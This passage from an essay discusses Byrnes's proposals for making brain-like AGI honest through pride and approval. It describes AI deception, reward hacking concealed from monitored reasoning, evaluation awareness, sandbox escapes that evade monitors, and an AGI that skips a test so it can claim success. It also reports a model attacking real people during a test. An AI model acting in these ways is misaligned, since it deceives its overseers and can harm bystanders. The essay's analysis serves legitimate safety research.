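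In 2018, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, compared this design to the solution to an older problem. Byrnes explains that an AI trying to get the highest possible score from a scoring program could rewrite the program to always give a high score. To prevent this, programmers can have the AI score its plans with the current program, which would give a low score to the plan to rewrite it. Similarly, an AI trying to get a high rating from a human could deceive or brainwash that human. If the human as they are now rates the plan, deception and brainwashing get low ratings.

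Demski saw two difficulties. First, no person could rate so many plans. Someone going about their day considers several plans a second, and a useful AGI might consider billions or trillions. The AGI would therefore need a learned model of the human, which might differ from the real person. Second, the model would have only the human's knowledge. If the AGI were inventing new technology, the model couldn't interpret many of its plans.

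Christiano suggested getting around these difficulties with Iterated Distillation and Amplification (the "IDA" in Byrnes's title), but Byrnes doesn't think it would work very well. He looks instead to human pride as an example of how a brain can judge its own plans in this way.

In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty, and would love to have his approval. Suppose Alex is certain he could trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The real Hugh would be impressed once the trick had worked. But Alex has to consider the plan before he can carry it out, and the Hugh he imagines already knows about the trick and is appalled. Approval Reward, the innate reward for being thought well of, makes the plan feel bad as soon as Alex imagines that reaction. Alex is therefore less likely to go through with it, however confident he is that it would succeed.

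Byrnes acknowledges that Alex might still do it if he had strong enough reasons. The real Hugh may be less honest than Alex thinks, but that makes no difference as long as Alex believes he is honest.

The example partly answers Demski's difficulties. An imagined Hugh can react to thousands of plans a day without any effort from the real one, and he doesn't always need to understand Alex's work. Byrnes mentions that a string theorist might be guided by how a cartoon character would see his conduct, although the character could not evaluate string theory. Judging whether a report matches what its author believes takes less knowledge than judging whether the theory in it is right. But many deceptive reports mislead readers using only true statements. To object to those, the judge would have to understand what the reader was likely to conclude.

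### Being honest and coming across as honest

Even if such a judge can exist, training might produce a different one. Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favorite celebrities admire people who know about wine. He enjoys their approval when he talks about wine and imagines it when they aren't there, so he starts to take pride in his knowledge.

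In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine. When he sees someone else's enthusiasm for it, he gets excited and begins to admire that person. He can then imagine that person admiring him for the same enthusiasm. Byrnes thinks there may also be some cross-talk in the brain between thoughts about one's own feelings and thoughts about other people's. He used to think this happened because people wrongly assume that others share their tastes. He now doubts that it depends on a false belief. If it doesn't, it would be more likely to last in an AGI too intelligent to hold a false belief for long, but he is still unsure how it works.

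An AGI could take pride in honesty by the person-first route if it admired someone who valued honesty. Programmers would have an advantage over parents because they could choose whose approval the AGI cares about, using software that recognizes particular people. But they would have less control over what it learned to do for that approval.

Suppose the supervisor approves of 100 reports, 95 honest and 5 false but convincing. The approval matches "come across as honest" in all 100 cases but "be honest" in only 95. Byrnes adds that an AGI would probably learn to come across as honest before it learned to be honest, because it learns by predicting what will happen next, and how it comes across immediately affects the other person's reaction. He expects the resulting AGI would lie, cheat and steal for approval.

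If the AGI learned real honesty first, programmers could try to stop its values from changing at that point, but Byrnes doubts they would get the chance.

He therefore prefers the desire-first route. Programmers would give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and pleasure in understanding. He hopes that these, combined with humanlike social drives, would develop into pride in being honest and clear with other people. He explains his own scrupulousness about honesty the same way.

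The AGI he has in mind would be usefully disagreeable. Most people don't think it is kind or helpful to keep arguing with someone who would rather drop the subject, so an AGI that took pride in being helpful, as most people understand the word, might flatter people. One that cared about the truth would tell people they were making a serious mistake even if they didn't want to hear it.

The theory is weakest in the step from wanting to understand something to wanting other people to understand it. Byrnes notes that any AGI with a goal would want to avoid confusion, because accurate beliefs help it reach the goal. But a con artist also needs accurate beliefs, so wanting them isn't enough to make an AGI honest. The theory therefore depends on admiration and cross-talk to turn pleasure in one's own understanding into concern for other people's, and this is the part Byrnes understands least. He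 calls the whole scheme convoluted, though he is encouraged that studying people led him to an idea he would never otherwise have had.

Even with the desire-first route, Byrnes would have the AGI talk to real people and care what they think, because it should share what it learns with them. He thinks wanting their approval has some good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, but it also brings back some of the temptation to flatter and deceive.

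### How the judge could go wrong

The fourth premise is the hardest to support, because it concerns situations that no person has faced. A reader of Byrnes's post on Alex and Hugh asked what would happen if the imagined judge approved of something that was not good. A real admirer may object when things go badly, but an imagined one cannot find out independently, so no feedback corrects the mistake. Byrnes replied that he was not proposing to copy this motive directly into an AGI. He compared himself to the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but built a plane that did not look like a bird.

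That is a fair account of what he was trying to do, but the objection stands. An imagined judge could know all the facts and still have the wrong values, like the Greek father's impartial spectator in the example from Adam Smith.

People could provide outside feedback by continuing to tell the AGI which actions are good or bad. Byrnes sees trouble whether they continue or stop. He calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", because their labels shape how the AGI feels about a plan.

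If people keep labeling the AGI's reports as honest or dishonest, some labels will eventually be wrong. Once the AGI develops technology that people don't understand, they will label some misleading reports as honest, and the AGI's idea of honesty will change to include them. Economists and AI researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to do well on it.

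If they stop, the AGI keeps its old reactions but continues to learn about the world, and the reactions may no longer mean what they once did. Suppose it learned that honesty means never writing a false sentence, and later came to communicate mostly through simulations that people can explore. A simulation can mislead without containing any sentences, so the old reaction would not apply to it. Byrnes thinks this could happen even without new technology, since thinking carefully about philosophy might change how the AGI understands the world.

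Programmers face a related dilemma over whether to fix any of the AGI's values. If they fix none, they cannot predict what it will want after its knowledge and technology have changed. But if they fix some, they rule out moral progress, and the fixed values may fit badly with what the AGI learns later.

In both dilemmas, Byrnes leans toward allowing change, partly because that is how people already live. He also hopes that an AGI that cared about honesty would itself look ahead and protect that value. But if change is allowed, the judge's standards depend on what real people say, which gives the AGI a reason to influence those people. The judge would object to an obvious plan to manipulate people, but perhaps not to a long series of small influences that each looked harmless.

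Byrnes discusses a similar danger in an AGI that has pride but also wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible. Pride might stop it from forcing drugs on everyone, because people would be horrified. But the AGI could still let social norms drift gradually until people accepted something much like that. His optimist replies that an AGI with foresight would notice the pattern and disapprove of it. His pessimist points out that human culture drifts without anyone planning it. Byrnes thinks the problem might be solvable if the desire for people's pleasure is strong enough to matter without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know how strong that is.

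Christiano is more hopeful that the overseer's judgment can be kept sound. An approval-directed AI would change how it makes decisions only if its overseer approved, so he suggests starting with simple AIs and simple overseers and improving both together. The overseer would become wiser but keep the same values. This plan depends on the early overseers recognizing which changes are improvements. Christiano also warns that someone who thought about a question for a very long time might come to care about different things, which is one reason he prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours.

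### What the economic models imply

Economic models of self-image describe people, so applying them to an AGI requires inference. They are mainly relevant to which kind of inner judge could keep an AGI honest when it is unobserved.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people have no reason to self-signal if they are certain to remember their motives (λ = 1). The same would be true of an AGI that kept complete records of its motives and could read them. It would learn nothing about its honesty from telling the truth, because it could look up why it had done so.

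However, a complete record of what happened inside an AGI might not show its motives, just as a person with a perfect scan of their own brain would not necessarily know how altruistic they were. An AGI that could not interpret its own records might still be unsure of its character and behave well to reassure itself. But people who want to oversee an AGI have good reason to make its motives as easy to read as possible, and the better they succeed, the less it could learn from its own good deeds. It would be unwise to rely on self-reassurance to keep an AGI honest, because that incentive weakens as oversight improves.

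A judge who reacts to the act itself does not have this problem. The imagined Hugh is appalled by the plan to trick him because Alex knows exactly what the plan is. Complete records and perfect self-knowledge would not change his reaction. Self-approval probably has to respond to the act in this way if it is to keep an AGI honest.

But the AGI could keep the relevant facts from such a judge, much as dictators in the hidden-payoff game chose not to learn what a stranger would lose. Suppose the AGI has finished another program that has a 50% chance of working. It can run a final test before it reports to its supervisor. Nobody can catch it if it lies, but knowingly lying would cause it a pang worth 10.

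| What the AGI does | If the program works | If the program fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the test and reports the result | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Skips the test and claims success | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The AGI does better to skip the test. It has not knowingly lied, so the judge has nothing obvious to condemn. Pride in honesty creates this temptation. An AGI without pride would lie about a failure and get 10 whatever the test showed, so it would have no reason to avoid the test.

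The AGI would run the test if the judge also disapproved of skipping it and this disapproval lowered the AGI's utility by more than 4, or if finding out the truth were worth more than 4 to it. The second condition is a point in favor of Byrnes's desire-first route, because an AGI that disliked being unsure would want to look, while one that cared only about never telling a lie might not.

Byrnes's account of human social drives suggests that this danger is real. Byrnes writes that people constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, largely based on which feels better. An AGI whose social drives worked the same way might learn not to think about the people a plan would hurt. It could also give another AI a vague instruction and avoid learning how that AI carried it out, as people did when they set an AI a goal that it could best reach by cheating.

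### Evidence from current language models

Current language models are not brain-like AGI. They first learn by predicting human-written text, so their apparent concern for approval may be largely imitation. Still, they offer some evidence about how a capable system behaves when it can tell that someone may be watching, and when training rewards it for how its conduct looks.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before their release, reports that in one test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading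 it. OpenAI also found that its AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

A model can consider that it is being tested and still behave as it would otherwise. But if it nearly always suspects a test, good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way in both situations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of Anthropic's tests, reviewers found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a specific choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

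According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed a security incident, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the reason was training or awareness of being tested. The same doubt would apply to an AGI that seemed to take pride in its honesty.

Getting caught may also be becoming less likely, which would weaken any honesty that depends on fear of exposure. In one AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of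 all cases, and AISI was testing a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Google has published evidence on the difference between being honest and seeming honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. The researchers looked at "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google reports these changes over the course of training:

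| | Change |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that it did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model had learned to mention its shortcuts less often without learning to take fewer of them. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. The penalty also came from outside the model, unlike a proud person's disapproval of their own conduct. But the run is a clear case of what Byrnes fears from the person-first route, in which a system learns to look good because its training responds to how it looks.

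The security incident may resemble information avoidance. During an AISI test of its hacking abilities in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, invalidly, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less often.

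This resembles a dictator who would share if they knew the facts but does not click the button to reveal them. The model could apparently give the right answer but did not act on it. But a direct question may have prompted a more careful answer than the model would have reached by itself, and the reasons it wrote down may not have been what led it to attack. Dictators avoided the facts less often when they had to say whether they wanted to look, so researchers could test the parallel by requiring the model to state whether real people would be harmed before it could act. If it still attacked after stating that they would be, a failure to look would not explain the attack.
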